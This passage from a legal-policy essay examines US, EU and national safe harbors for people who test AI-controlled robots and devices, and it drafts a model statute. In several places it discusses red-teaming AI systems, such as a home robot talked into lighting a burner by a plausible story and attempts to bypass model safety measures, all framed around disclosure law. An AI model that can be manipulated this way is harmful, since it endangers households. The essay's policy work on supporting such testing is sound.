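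The rules for medical devices are stricter. Since March 2023, a company seeking FDA clearance or approval for a device that has software and can connect to the internet has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The plan must include procedures for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker about a flaw first and publish it after an agreed or customary delay. The company must also list the device's software components and provide updates. These duties generally don't apply to devices already on the market unless the maker seeks approval for a change, so many older pumps aren't covered.

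The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates home robots. It has no general rule requiring makers to accept vulnerability reports or keep software secure. But a company must notify the commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A well-documented report that a robot exceeds its force limit could trigger that duty, but a report that strangers can watch through its cameras probably would not, because the commission deals mainly with physical injury.

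The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 2027, they will also need a policy for coordinated disclosure. An American company that sells the same home robot in the US and the EU will then have to accept outside reports under European law, even though no general US rule requires it to.

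## Safe harbors outside copyright law

A maker that has a duty to accept a report can still sue the person who sent it, even after fixing the flaw. Outside copyright law, testers must look to legislatures, prosecutors or the makers themselves for protection.

| | Statute | Prosecutors' policy | Company promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A legislature | A justice ministry or prosecution service | The company that makes or runs the product |
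| Whom it binds | Prosecutors and courts, and sometimes companies that want to sue | Prosecutors in that office | That company alone |
| What it usually demands | Prompt reporting, minimal intrusion, no demand for money | Good faith and care to avoid harm | Staying within the company's published rules |
| How it ends | The legislature changes the law | The office rewrites the policy | The company withdraws it, normally for future work only |

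Suppose a tester buys a home robot and discovers that a visitor can get it to light a gas burner under a dish towel by telling it a plausible story. When the tester reports this, the maker replies that the robot works as designed and warns the tester not to publish. A policy limiting prosecution, like the US Justice Department's, is little help because this tester fears a lawsuit. A statute limiting such lawsuits or a promise from the maker not to sue might help more.

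### Belgium's reporting procedure

Belgium's cybersecurity agency says the country was the first in Europe to adopt a comprehensive national safe harbor for ethical hackers, according to PortSwigger's *Belgium launches nationwide safe harbor for ethical hackers*. Before then, hacking without permission was a crime there even if the hacker meant well (DLA Piper, *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law*, 2023). The new rules took effect on February 15, 2023, and are now part of a cybersecurity law of April 2024.

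Anyone may look for flaws in systems located in Belgium without asking the organization that runs them. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Vulnerability reporting to the CCB* lists what testers must do in return:

- They do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that the flaw exists. If a small demonstration is enough, they stop there. Malware, phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a system are normally out of bounds.
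- They act without intent to defraud or harm. They may not try to sell the finding to the organization or anyone else, unless the organization agreed to a reward beforehand.
- They send a short notice to the organization and the agency within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours.
- They publish nothing about the flaw without the agency's agreement.
- They keep only the data they need and delete it within a reasonable time after reporting.

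The police, the intelligence services, major nuclear sites and a few other bodies also require a written agreement before anyone tests their systems.

Testers who meet the conditions have a defense to offenses including unauthorized access, copying data, intercepting communications and possessing hacking tools. The agency says the protection is both civil and criminal, so it can cover more than a prosecutors' policy. But the defense applies only under Belgian law. If a robot in Antwerp sends its requests to a hosted model in Ohio, the defense does not protect a tester from American law for breaking into that server.

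The procedure seems to cover the robot that lights the burner. Belgian law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat," and EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include actions that could harm a system's users or other people. Starting a fire by lying to a robot is plausibly such an action. The definition fits less well when a robot fails to notice a crouching child, because nobody is exploiting the weakness.

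The 24-hour deadline is hard to apply to unpredictable behavior. If the robot lights the burner once in 30 attempts, it is hard to say when the tester discovered the flaw. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *FAQ on the legal vulnerability reporting procedure* allows a reasonable period for checking before the 24 hours begin. That is probably enough time to repeat the trial, but not to finish a six-month study of how often the robot lights the burner.

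The tester asks the agency for permission to publish, and the maker cannot veto publication. If the agency has not refused within 90 days, the tester may treat the request as approved. The agency considers how severe the flaw is, whether the affected systems have a fix, how likely others are to find and exploit it, and the organization's position. A refusal would prevent the tester from publishing while families continue to use the robot. Under the US copyright exemption, the tester decides when to publish.

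This tester may not need the procedure, which is voluntary. The agency says that researchers who commit none of the listed offenses don't necessarily need its protection. Someone who only talked to their own robot has probably committed no offense, so they could publish without asking, though the maker might still sue for defamation or breach of contract. The procedure is more useful to someone who also got into the maker's servers.

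There is little public evidence of how much people use the law. The agency names its best contributors on a "Wall of Fame," and a government hacking event in 2024 took place under the law, according to news.belgium.be (2024). Neither shows how many people have reported flaws or how many reports failed to meet the conditions. The agency and the public prosecutor's office check compliance together, so testers learn whether they qualified only after telling the authorities what they did.

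### Portugal, Malta and Latvia

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, gave other EU countries a chance to follow Belgium. Its preamble encourages governments to shield researchers from prosecution and civil liability but doesn't require them to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Protecting Good Faith Security Research* counts 19 EU members that have written the directive into national law. Of these, only Belgium, Malta and Portugal included explicit protection for researchers.

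Portugal's decree was published on December 4, 2025. It took effect on April 3, 2026, according to *The new Portuguese Legal Regime on Cybersecurity* (Cruz Santos, 2026). It adds a provision to the cybercrime law that exempts from punishment certain acts that serve the public interest in cybersecurity. Testers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and seek no improper financial gain. They must also report promptly, avoid banned techniques such as phishing, and delete the data they obtained no later than ten days after the fix (HackerOne, *A Safer Future for Security Research*). They must not violate data protection law either (Infosecurity Magazine, *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*).

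The deletion rule suits a leaked customer database, since nobody needs a copy once the leak is closed, but it suits a robot's AI model less well. Retraining might cut the rate at which the robot lights the burner from one in 30 to one in 3,000, but it is unclear whether that counts as a fix. The tester would also want to keep the recordings to compare the robot's behavior before and after retraining. If those recordings contain data covered by the rule, deleting them could prevent anyone else from checking the comparison.

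Both countries' rules on financial gain would probably exclude MedSec, the firm whose pay depended partly on a bet against a pacemaker company's shares. The wording of the US exemption doesn't make clear whether it would cover such a firm. Portugal's provision removes punishment but may not stop a robot maker from suing for damages.

Malta changed its law after prosecuting people who had reported a flaw. In October 2022, a group of computer science students and a professor found that an app for scheduling students' lessons exposed personal data. They told the developers, and the authorities charged them under the computer misuse law. The president eventually pardoned them. Under an April 2025 order, researchers who follow coordinated disclosure do not commit the offense of unauthorized access.

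Latvia's defense ministry published draft rules in July 2026 and took comments until August 28. The rules would let researchers probe the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure, so they would not cover most home robots. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, objects that protection under the draft depends on what happens to the system rather than on what the researcher intended. A careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system crashed.

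The same rule would be harsh on robot testers, because a single unexpected message can make a walking robot fall over. Latvia's ministry has a reason for the rule, since the organization didn't agree to the test and shouldn't have to pay for the damage. But testers who destroy their own robots harm nobody else. One feature of the draft would help robot testers anywhere. According to its explanatory notes, organizations could not use their own programs' terms to narrow the legal right to disclose.

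### Germany and the United Kingdom

In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry proposed to legalize accessing a system with the intent to find and report a security flaw, if the access was necessary to find it. The report could go to the system's operator, the software's maker or the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office. The governing coalition collapsed that month and the proposal lapsed. The next coalition promised security researchers legal certainty, but Germany then adopted its NIS 2 law without explicitly protecting them.

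A different German proposal could make researchers less willing to report flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, a July 2026 draft on the intelligence services would have the BSI tell the foreign intelligence service about software flaws, including unpatched ones. A flaw that lets outsiders see through a home robot's cameras would interest intelligence services. If a safe harbor requires researchers to report to the government, they need to trust that the government will help fix the flaw.

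Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defense for security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to look at creating one. In February 2026 members of Parliament withdrew two amendments on the subject after ministers assured them that change was coming, according to the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform. The government then placed the reform in a planned National Security Bill.

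In May, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plan, that the defense would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without confirming that it was real. They would also need British nationality and an accreditation held by about 300 people, roughly 0.4% of the profession. The government had not published the bill by mid-July, but by early September *Policy Pulse* was referring to a "live" reform clause.

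The reported version would be nearly useless for testing AI behavior. Talking to a robot is not scanning. A robot that lights a burner once may also have misheard, so the tester has to repeat the request to learn whether there is a flaw, and the rule about stopping would forbid that.

Accredited researchers would also have to do the work personally. The plan did not address automated testing by AI agents, which security firms increasingly use. In August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit treated an AI agent as a tool and held that, under the CFAA, the user who directs it is the one who accesses the website. On that approach, a researcher who uses an agent to run tests is responsible for them just as if they had typed every request.

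The British government reportedly worries that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. The industry replies that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States are less restrictive and have not reported trouble prosecuting criminals. This is some evidence against the worry, although it comes from companies that want the change. It also doesn't show that a defense without conditions would be safe, because Belgium's defense has many conditions.

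### Reverse engineering under EU copyright law

The Belgian and Portuguese laws excuse computer crimes but not copyright infringement, so a tester in Europe who decrypts a robot's control software also has to consider the EU's 2009 Software Directive. The directive gives testers some rights that depend on fair use under American law.

Anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, to learn the ideas behind it. A contract cannot take this right away. The right protects a tester who watches how a robot responds to different requests, but it doesn't cover decompiling, which means turning the machine code back into something a programmer can read.

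The EU's software directive allows decompiling a program when necessary to make another program work with it, a purpose as narrow as the one in section 1201(f) of the US statute. In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice added a more useful ground. A Belgian government office had decompiled part of a program to switch off a faulty function. The court held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. A contract may set conditions on such corrections but may not prohibit them entirely.

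A tester who decompiles a robot's software to find and correct a fault in its grip control has a good argument under *Top System*. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to publish the fault and leave the correction to the maker, because the ruling allows decompiling only as far as the correction requires. It is weaker still for someone testing the robot with the burner, if that robot's software works as the maker intended.

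The EU's general ban on circumventing digital locks, adopted in 2001, does not apply to ordinary computer programs. The Software Directive instead targets people who distribute tools whose only purpose is to defeat a program's protection, or who possess them for commercial purposes. A tester who breaks the lock on control software therefore does not violate EU copyright rules by that act alone, whereas in the United States the same act violates section 1201 unless an exemption applies.

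The line is less clear when software is combined with other works. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice applied the general ban to video games because they also contain graphics and sound. A robot maker could argue that recorded speech or animated faces bring its software under the same ban. A tester would answer that these are a minor part of a robot built for another purpose, such as washing dishes.

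### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security duties on makers of home robots and other connected products but gives testers no immunity. The Act excludes cars and medical devices because other EU rules cover their security.

A maker that learns of attacks on its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A tester's private report doesn't trigger these requirements unless it reveals that someone is already attacking customers.

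From December 2027, makers must have a disclosure policy, give an address for reports, and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The tester with the burner video will have an address to send it to, and a maker that ignores a genuine vulnerability will risk a fine. But the act does not require the disclosure policy to include a promise not to sue.

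### Company promises not to sue

Many companies voluntarily publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders which systems they may test, which methods are off limits and where to report flaws. A policy that also authorizes the testing can defeat a claim of unauthorized access. Belgium's cybersecurity agency treats these policies as a form of contract that the tester accepts by taking part.

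In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four other agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published joint advice on writing vulnerability disclosure policies. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which CISA led, includes a model clause in which a company tells researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow its policy that it considers their work authorized and "will not recommend or pursue legal action."

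The guidance also recommends the widest possible scope for testing, and advises companies to agree on reasonable time frames for disclosure and avoid blanket nondisclosure agreements. A robot maker that follows it could ask the tester to wait for a fix but should not demand permanent silence. The guidance is only advice, and *Policy Pulse* points out that it does not change any statute under which a researcher might be prosecuted.

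If another business, such as the supplier of the robot's vision software, sues the tester, the model clause commits the company only to "make this authorization known." The guidance also lists activities that companies may want to prohibit, including copying data and "making changes to the system." Those bans make sense for a company's servers, but a robot maker that copied them unchanged would exclude testers who modify robots they own.

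Definitions can also narrow a promise. IBM (2025) protects research on a "security flaw or vulnerability," almost the same words as the US copyright exemption, and asks researchers to avoid harm to individuals, the public "and IBM." A robot maker with a similarly worded policy could argue that a robot lighting a burner on request is not a security flaw, and that the test was not designed to avoid harm to the company. The second argument is weak if "harm" to the company means damage to its systems, but testers would prefer wording that avoids the dispute.

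### Promises that cover AI behavior

Disclosure policies generally exclude flaws unrelated to security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. AI researchers have therefore asked for separate promises of protection. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

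The same three researchers and many colleagues set out a fuller proposal in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They ask AI companies for a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the usual rules of disclosure, and a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such research.

The technical promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, is harder to keep because a researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime sends the same requests as a criminal. Under the proposal, companies could let independent institutions, such as universities, decide who gets protected access, or they could give suspended researchers an explanation and an impartial appeal. Selecting researchers in advance keeps out most impostors but excludes hobbyists who notice a problem with their robot at home.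 Anyone can appeal a suspension, but the account stays closed until someone rules on the appeal.

For robots that run on hosted models, a company's promise not to close a tester's account may matter more than its promise not to take legal action, because closing the account can also disable the robot.

The follow-up by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed standard forms for reporting AI flaws, company programs that accept more than security flaws, and a center that would pass reports to every developer affected. If five robot makers licensed the same model, one could fix the burner problem with a rule in its own control software without the other four ever hearing about it. The center would address that, provided it also protected the tester from the four companies that had made no promise.

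HackerOne published a standard text covering part of this agenda on January 20, 2026. Its *Safe Harbor* contains two promises that HackerOne's customers can make to researchers. The older one covers security research and is on by default for new programs. The AI version covers unintended outputs, attempts to bypass safety measures and other probing of a model's behavior, and companies must opt in to it. HackerOne says a company may not withdraw either promise retroactively or decide alone whether research was in good faith.

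A program covers only the products the maker lists, whichever promise the maker adopts. A robot maker could adopt the AI promise and list only its website and phone app, leaving the robot out. If the robot is listed, the tester with the burner video is in a strong position, because the AI promise covers unsafe behavior whether or not anyone calls it a security flaw. If the maker adopted only the default promise, the finding could fall outside the protection because the maker claims the robot works as designed. That claim would also weaken any demand that the tester wait for a fix, since the maker has denied that anything needs fixing.

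### What vehicle and robot makers have promised

General Motors and John Deere both opposed the vehicle security exemption in 2015, but HackerOne now cites them as examples of organizations that promise not to sue good-faith researchers. This is a real change, but a company that controls the terms of its promise gives up less than it would under an exemption it can't revoke.

In a 2018 policy, Tesla said that it would not treat approved researchers' work on registered vehicles as unauthorized access, or bring copyright claims over the digital locks they broke. It also said that their software changes would not void the warranty. Researchers had to get Tesla's approval and register the car first, so the policy was closer to a permit than a safe harbor open to anyone.

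These promises concern security research, so they may not cover a report that a car brakes late for cyclists. The model policies were also written mainly for software and networks, which leaves questions about physical trials unanswered. HackerOne's definition, for example, requires testers to work in a way designed to avoid harm, but it doesn't specify whether using a test track is enough or who pays for the damage if a robot starts a fire. A company's waiver covers only its own claims, so an injured neighbor could still sue the tester.

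Unlike the DJI bounty program, whose terms Kevin Finisterre rejected, HackerOne's standard protects good-faith research by default and doesn't require researchers to accept new terms when they submit a report.

### Bills in Congress

The main bills on vulnerability disclosure before Congress would make companies accept reports from testers without protecting the testers. H.R. 872 would require federal contractors to have disclosure policies. It had passed the House and was awaiting action in the Senate in February 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*.

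A weaker version is in section 1507 of the annual defense bill, which the House passed 216 to 212 on July 22. It would require regulators to update purchasing rules so that certain contractors can receive reports about flaws in the federal information systems they operate. The Senate's version had no equivalent as of August, and a nearly identical provision failed in an earlier defense bill.

Neither measure contains a safe harbor for researchers. Both concern federal contractors, so they would not help someone testing an ordinary home robot. If the Army bought the same robot and a contractor ran the system that controls it, the contractor might have to accept a report about the burner, but the tester would still depend on the maker's promise not to sue.

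## How a safe harbor for robot testing could be written

A law that protected a whole robot test would have to combine protections that now exist separately and add some that testers don't have. The model below takes the form of an act of Congress because only Congress could lift all the liabilities involved. Its main published source is the exemption that AI researchers proposed in *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024). Other parts come from the current security research exemption and from foreign laws. Wording that comes from none of these sources is marked as new. The waiting periods are starting points for negotiation.

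### Which machines and which flaws

> 1. This law covers any machine whose movement, force or heat an AI model controls, and all software, models and data stored in it.

The Hacking Policy Council took its definition of AI from an existing federal statute, and this clause can use the same one. The clause adds a new limit by covering only machines that act physically. In 2024, the companies that license copy protection for discs feared that an AI exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it. This clause does not cover a player that uses AI to sharpen the picture, but it covers a delivery drone or a robotic arm at a fryer.

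The clause covers all of a machine's software because the fault may lie outside the AI model, for example in a fixed speed limit. It also names models and data, to avoid the argument over whether a model's weights are a computer program. Because the clause applies only to AI-controlled machines, it would not help someone who suspected a carmaker of cheating on emissions tests, as Volkswagen did, unless the car was self-driving.

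> 2. Testing means looking for, studying or correcting a security flaw, or any behavior that could injure people, damage property, invade privacy or discriminate unlawfully. This definition applies even if no one attacked the machine and it works as its maker intended.

Senator Mark Warner suggested something similar in 2024. In a letter quoted by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, he asked the Copyright Office to consider covering "both security and safety flaws or vulnerabilities," and mentioned malfunctions and misuse that could cause physical harm. The Justice Department's computer crime section also recommended protecting research on harmful outputs. The clause's second sentence, which is new, covers the robot that lights a burner when a visitor tells it a plausible story, even if the maker says the robot works as designed.

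Opponents can argue that almost any behavior fits this description. The disc-lock licensors told the U.S. Copyright Office that the purposes proposed in 2024 were "effectively without any limit at all." A rival could decrypt a robot's software to learn how it grasps fragile objects and claim to be studying why it breaks glasses.

The best answer is to keep the existing requirement that testing be the sole reason for breaking the lock. The rival would then lose protection, because it also wanted to copy the grip. An honest study of broken glasses would qualify, which seems acceptable even if the study embarrassed the maker.

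### Who may test

> 3. Anyone may rely on this law without registering. Testers may break locks only for testing, and must write down beforehand what the test is for, how it will work and what precautions they will take. They still qualify if they are paid, teach or publish. If a tester produces this written plan, a maker that sues must prove that the tester broke a condition.

The current exemption is also open to anyone. The written plan and the rule about proof are new.

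Makers have a serious argument for requiring testers to be qualified. A humanoid robot can break bones, and an amateur who removes a force limit may not know what else depended on it. Similarly, states license electricians partly because bad wiring can kill the neighbors.

It would be safer to regulate dangerous tests, whoever performs them, than to protect only registered researchers. Qualifications are a poor guide to who will test safely. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek were among the best-known car security researchers in the world when they remotely disabled a Jeep's transmission on a highway, and they would have passed almost any professional exam. A registration requirement would also exclude people who discover a danger by accident, such as a disabled owner who uses the robot every day.

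Companies give explicit permission for testing only to the people they select. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, one of the people behind the 2024 safe harbor proposal said that less prominent researchers fear losing their accounts, and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies they test.

A law open to everyone needs a way to recognize bad faith. Warner asked for clear signs of good faith, and the Hacking Policy Council answered with safeguards copied from existing exemptions. Some of those safeguards are vague, which is worse if the company being tested interprets them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a shorter version of the 2024 proposal, reported that companies like Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting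 in good faith.

A written plan gives a judge firmer evidence of why someone ran a test, and it makes it harder for the tester to invent a research purpose after getting caught. Writing one takes a hobbyist about an hour. A dishonest tester can write a plan too, so it can't be the only evidence. A maker could still use the tester's emails or conduct to show that the plan was a pretext.

### Access to the onboard model and the maker's servers

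> 4. Testers may break any lock on a machine and copy what is stored in it if they lawfully acquired the machine or its owner or operator lets them test it. An ordinary purchase is lawful even if the buyer did not mention the test. Testers must encrypt the copies and share them only with people named in the plan. They may also examine traffic between the machine and the maker's servers, and send requests through their own accounts within ordinary customers' limits.

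The rules on acquisition and permission come from the current exemption. The sentence about ordinary purchases, the rules on storing copies and the limits on server access are new.

Makers will worry most about the onboard model. Its weights may have cost many millions of dollars to train, and a competitor could use a leaked copy immediately. Testers can rightly reply that thieves who buy the robot can already attack its encryption, but a safe harbor would also put decrypted copies in university labs, some of which have poor security. The clause therefore limits who may hold a copy. A tester who posted the weights online would lose protection and face a trade secret claim.

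The rule for the servers should be narrower, because they belong to someone else and other customers use them. In 2024 NTIA wanted to drop the permission requirement, but the Register worried about abuse and about what uninvited testing would cost providers. Limiting testers to their own accounts and ordinary usage would address much of her concern.

Testers may object that ordinary limits are too low for finding rare failures. Suppose a hosted model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 requests. If each request is independent, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer in n requests is:

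1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 300 requests, the chance is about 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. At 100 requests a day, that would take a month, so the limit slows the study without preventing it. A failure that happened once in 100,000 requests would take more than eight years to find this way.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* mentions a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for a separate connection to companies' models for research on that scale, with independent third-party review. Congress could require such a connection for the hosted models that robots use, but would then have to decide who pays for the computing. A reasonable start would be to charge researchers the ordinary price for the extra requests.

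### Bystanders, test sites and insurance

> 5. In a physical trial, testers must keep everyone who has not agreed to take part out of the machine's reach, and must be able to stop or restrain the machine safely. On public roads, they may record what a car does but may not alter or interfere with its driving. If a machine could seriously injure a participant, testers must carry liability insurance. A tester who breaks this clause loses protection for that trial, but not for earlier work on the software.

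The current exemption requires only an environment designed to avoid harm. The proposed wording adds detail that would exclude the highway part of the Jeep demonstration and allow an owner to record what a car's sensors detect during a normal drive. Its last sentence specifies whether a reckless test in a park makes an earlier, harmless decryption illegal.

A fixed rule about reach may be too strict for a delivery robot that malfunctions only in crowds. The tester could recruit a crowd of volunteers, but insurance matters then, because the volunteers may not realize that a graduate student running the test couldn't pay a large hospital bill. Without insurance, the cost might fall on the injured person, or on a maker that never agreed to the test.

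An insurance requirement could also restrict who tests robots, as a license would. If insurers refuse to cover hobbyists, or charge them thousands of dollars a year, only institutions will test. Suppose an insurer expects one $150,000 injury in every 2,000 days of testing. It would need to charge $75 a day to cover claims, plus its own costs, which many small groups could afford for a short trial. But there are no good public records of accidents during robot tests, and an insurer that has to guess the risk will probably charge more.

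The clause therefore requires insurance only if a participant could suffer serious injury. A tester who uses a crash dummy and keeps everyone behind a barrier doesn't need it, and neither does someone who only reads software. A university's general policy might be enough for its staff. A hobbyist would need to check their home insurance, because these policies often exclude business activities and may not cover paid testing.

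### Other people's data

> 6. Testers must use only their own machines and accounts if those are enough to prove a flaw. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, keep only what they need to prove the flaw, and tell the maker within three days. They must delete the data once the maker confirms the flaw.

Belgium's law has similar limits on intrusion and on keeping data. The preference for testing on the tester's own machines is new. It would work for flaws like the one in DJI's robot vacuums, which a tester could have proved using two vacuums they owned.

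Makers may play down a flaw when nobody can show how many homes it affects, but a regulator can require the maker to provide that number. Letting testers look into more people's living rooms to improve the estimate would harm the people the research should protect.

Testers' duty to delete evidence of a flaw starts only when the maker confirms the flaw. Otherwise, a maker could deny the flaw and wait for the evidence to disappear. Testers may keep recordings of their own robots because they need them to check whether a later update worked. Ordinary privacy law still applies if those recordings show visitors.

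### When testers may publish

> 7. Testers must report a flaw to the maker before publishing anything about it. Seven days later, they may warn the public and explain how to stay safe. They may publish full details once the maker has fixed the flaw, denied that it needs fixing, or had 90 days to fix it. A safety regulator may extend this period once, by up to 90 days. If the flaw is already hurting people, or criminals are using it, testers may publish a warning at once.

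The Copyright Office declined to set a disclosure rule in 2015. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day period well known in security research, and Belgium's cybersecurity agency has 90 days to refuse permission to publish. Separating an early warning from the full details is new.

Makers fear copycat attacks, and the fear is more reasonable for machines than for websites. A company can repair its own website in an afternoon, but a robot may need a new part, and its owner may ignore a recall. Some older insulin pumps could not be repaired. If someone publishes instructions for an attack while thousands of vulnerable machines are still in use, a copycat may hurt someone.

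Researchers also have good reasons to distrust waiting periods. Some makers act only when a publication date is approaching. Criminals may already know about the flaw, and families will keep using the robot while the tester stays quiet. A rule that delays speech also raises a First Amendment question. Under this clause, a tester who publishes early commits no new offense but loses the safe harbor's protection. A court might decide that this penalty burdens speech too much.

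An early warning resolves much of the conflict between informing owners and keeping details from attackers, because the two groups usually need different information. For example, a warning not to leave a robot alone near a stove protects a family without revealing which words make the robot light the burner.

The distinction is weaker for robots that take spoken orders. With an ordinary software flaw, an attacker may need weeks to turn a vague description into a working attack. But a malicious visitor who reads a warning that visitors can talk a robot into lighting the burner will know roughly what to try. The warning still seems worth giving, because the attacker usually has to be within earshot and the owner can prevent the harm by unplugging the robot.

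Regulators could add 90 days to the wait before details of the flaw are published, but they could not delay the warning. The extension would suit a car recall in which a fix exists but most owners haven't installed it yet. Regulators should have to publish their reasons for each extension, or makers will ask for one every time.

The clause would also deny protection to a firm like MedSec, whose pay depended partly on a bet against a pacemaker company's shares. MedSec told the public without first telling the maker, so no one would need to inquire into its motives. But another firm could still bet against a robot maker, report the flaw and publish a frightening warning a week later. Congress could require anyone with such a stake to declare it and to warn only a regulator during the first 90 days.

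### Sharing tools

> 8. Testers may build tools for breaking locks and hire others to use them. Testers may share the tools privately with the maker, with regulators, and with other testers who agree to follow this law. They may not offer the tools to the public.

NTIA gave the best reason for a clause like this in 2024, when it told the Copyright Office that most people who benefit from exemptions can use them only with someone else's help, and that without that help an exemption could be "a de facto nullity." The limit on whom testers may share with is new.

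A maker can argue that a privately shared tool won't stay private, because one careless recipient could post it. People could then use it to copy the robot's software or remove its safety limits. Researchers, by contrast, complain that other people can't properly check a result if its most difficult step is secret.

The clause favors checking by other testers over publication to everyone. A second university could get the tool by writing a plan and agreeing to the conditions, without having to break the lock on its own. Journalists and curious owners would benefit less, but they could still read the findings. The restriction doesn't cover programs that only measure a robot's movements. Deceptive phrases or printed signs would count as details under clause 7.

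### Contract terms and closed accounts

> 9. A contract term has no effect if it forbids testing or publication that this law protects. A maker may not close an account or disable a machine because of protected testing. It may suspend an account to prevent harm to others or an unusual load on its servers, but it must give reasons, answer an appeal within ten days and leave the machine's basic functions working.

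The rule about contracts resembles EU software law, which gives users some rights that a contract can't remove. The appeal comes from a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, who asked companies to offer appeals voluntarily. The duty to keep the machine working is new.

Companies will say that they can't tell a tester from a criminal while the requests are arriving. Someone who asks a robot 50 times to unlock a neighbor's door might be either. The clause lets the company act first, as long as it explains itself afterwards. Testers could get stronger protection by registering their account names with an independent body, such as a university, which the company would have to consult before suspending them. Registration would be optional, and nobody would need it just to study a robot at home.

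"Basic functions" would need a definition for each kind of machine. A robot that relies on a hosted model for all its planning can't do much without it, so the maker might have to keep running a restricted service that lets the robot fetch a drink but not operate the stove.

The argument for leaving all this to companies is that they can adapt their rules faster than Congress can, but their record is mixed. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had kept the promise.

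### Which liabilities disappear

> 10. Testers who meet these conditions are not liable for protected acts under copyright law (including section 1201), computer crime law, contract law or trade secret law. They remain liable for injuries, damage, invasions of privacy, defamation, threats and theft. A maker that sues testers who met the conditions must pay their legal costs.

This goes far beyond the Hacking Policy Council's 2024 proposal, which left qualifying researchers open to liability under other laws, including the CFAA. The proposal could not protect them from those laws because the Librarian of Congress can lift only the ban on breaking digital locks.

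A safe harbor that protects testers from makers' claims should not also protect them from injury claims. A neighbor injured in a test had no say in it and gets no special benefit from it. But when a tester finds a real flaw, much of the maker's loss comes from people learning the truth about its product.

The rule about legal costs is new, and it responds to evidence that makers threaten researchers much more often than they sue. Threats work partly because testers who would win in court can't afford to defend themselves. If a maker that lost had to pay the tester's legal costs, more lawyers might take such cases. Makers could fairly ask that testers who lose pay the maker's costs, but that would frighten honest testers who were unsure whether they had met every condition.

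### Five ways to get there

Congress might never pass the whole model. Parts of it could come from elsewhere, and some could come much sooner.

| Route | What it could lift | What it would leave | Earliest likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition in the next triennial rulemaking | The ban on breaking locks | Limits on sharing tools, computer crime law, contracts, trade secrets, account closures | October 2030 |
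| Permanent change to section 1201 | The bans on breaking locks and on sharing tools | Computer crime law, contracts, trade secrets, account closures | When Congress acts |
| Change to the CFAA | Federal charges and lawsuits over unauthorized access | Copyright, contracts, account closures, and state laws unless Congress overrides them | When Congress acts |
| Conditions set by regulators or public buyers | The maker's own claims and account closures | Prosecution, and claims by suppliers that made no promise | The next purchase, or several years for a new regulation |
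| Voluntary promise | The maker's own claims and account closures | Prosecution and other companies' claims | The day the maker publishes it |

#### A petition after the 2024 refusal

The U.S. Copyright Office stopped taking petitions for the current round in August 2026, so a new petition for robots would normally have to wait for the next one. The petition could be much simpler than the model clause. The existing exemption covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability," and a petitioner could ask the Office to add "or safety" after "security," much as Warner suggested.

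According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), the complete legal argument and evidence should follow the petition, in the first round of comments. Supporters could use the time before 2030 to collect what the AI researchers lacked in 2024:

- **The machines and their locks.** The 2024 supporters didn't discuss any device that a tester could buy. A robotics lab could take apart several popular home robots and document which files the makers had encrypted.
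- **Proof that the lock is the obstacle.** The U.S. Copyright Office requires supporters to show that they could lawfully get access if it weren't for section 1201. A lab could show that physical trials had revealed a dangerous movement, but that it couldn't find the cause without decrypting the model.
- **Projects that someone dropped or narrowed.** The Register accepted that supporters don't always need examples of legal threats, but she wanted more than general statements about fear. A dated research proposal and a lawyer's advice not to decrypt would be much stronger.
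- **Similarities between the machines.** The Register refused a repair exemption for all industrial equipment partly because the machines, users and licenses varied too much. A petition that covered home robots, cars and factory arms would need evidence about each of them, and would have to show that the research and the locks were alike.

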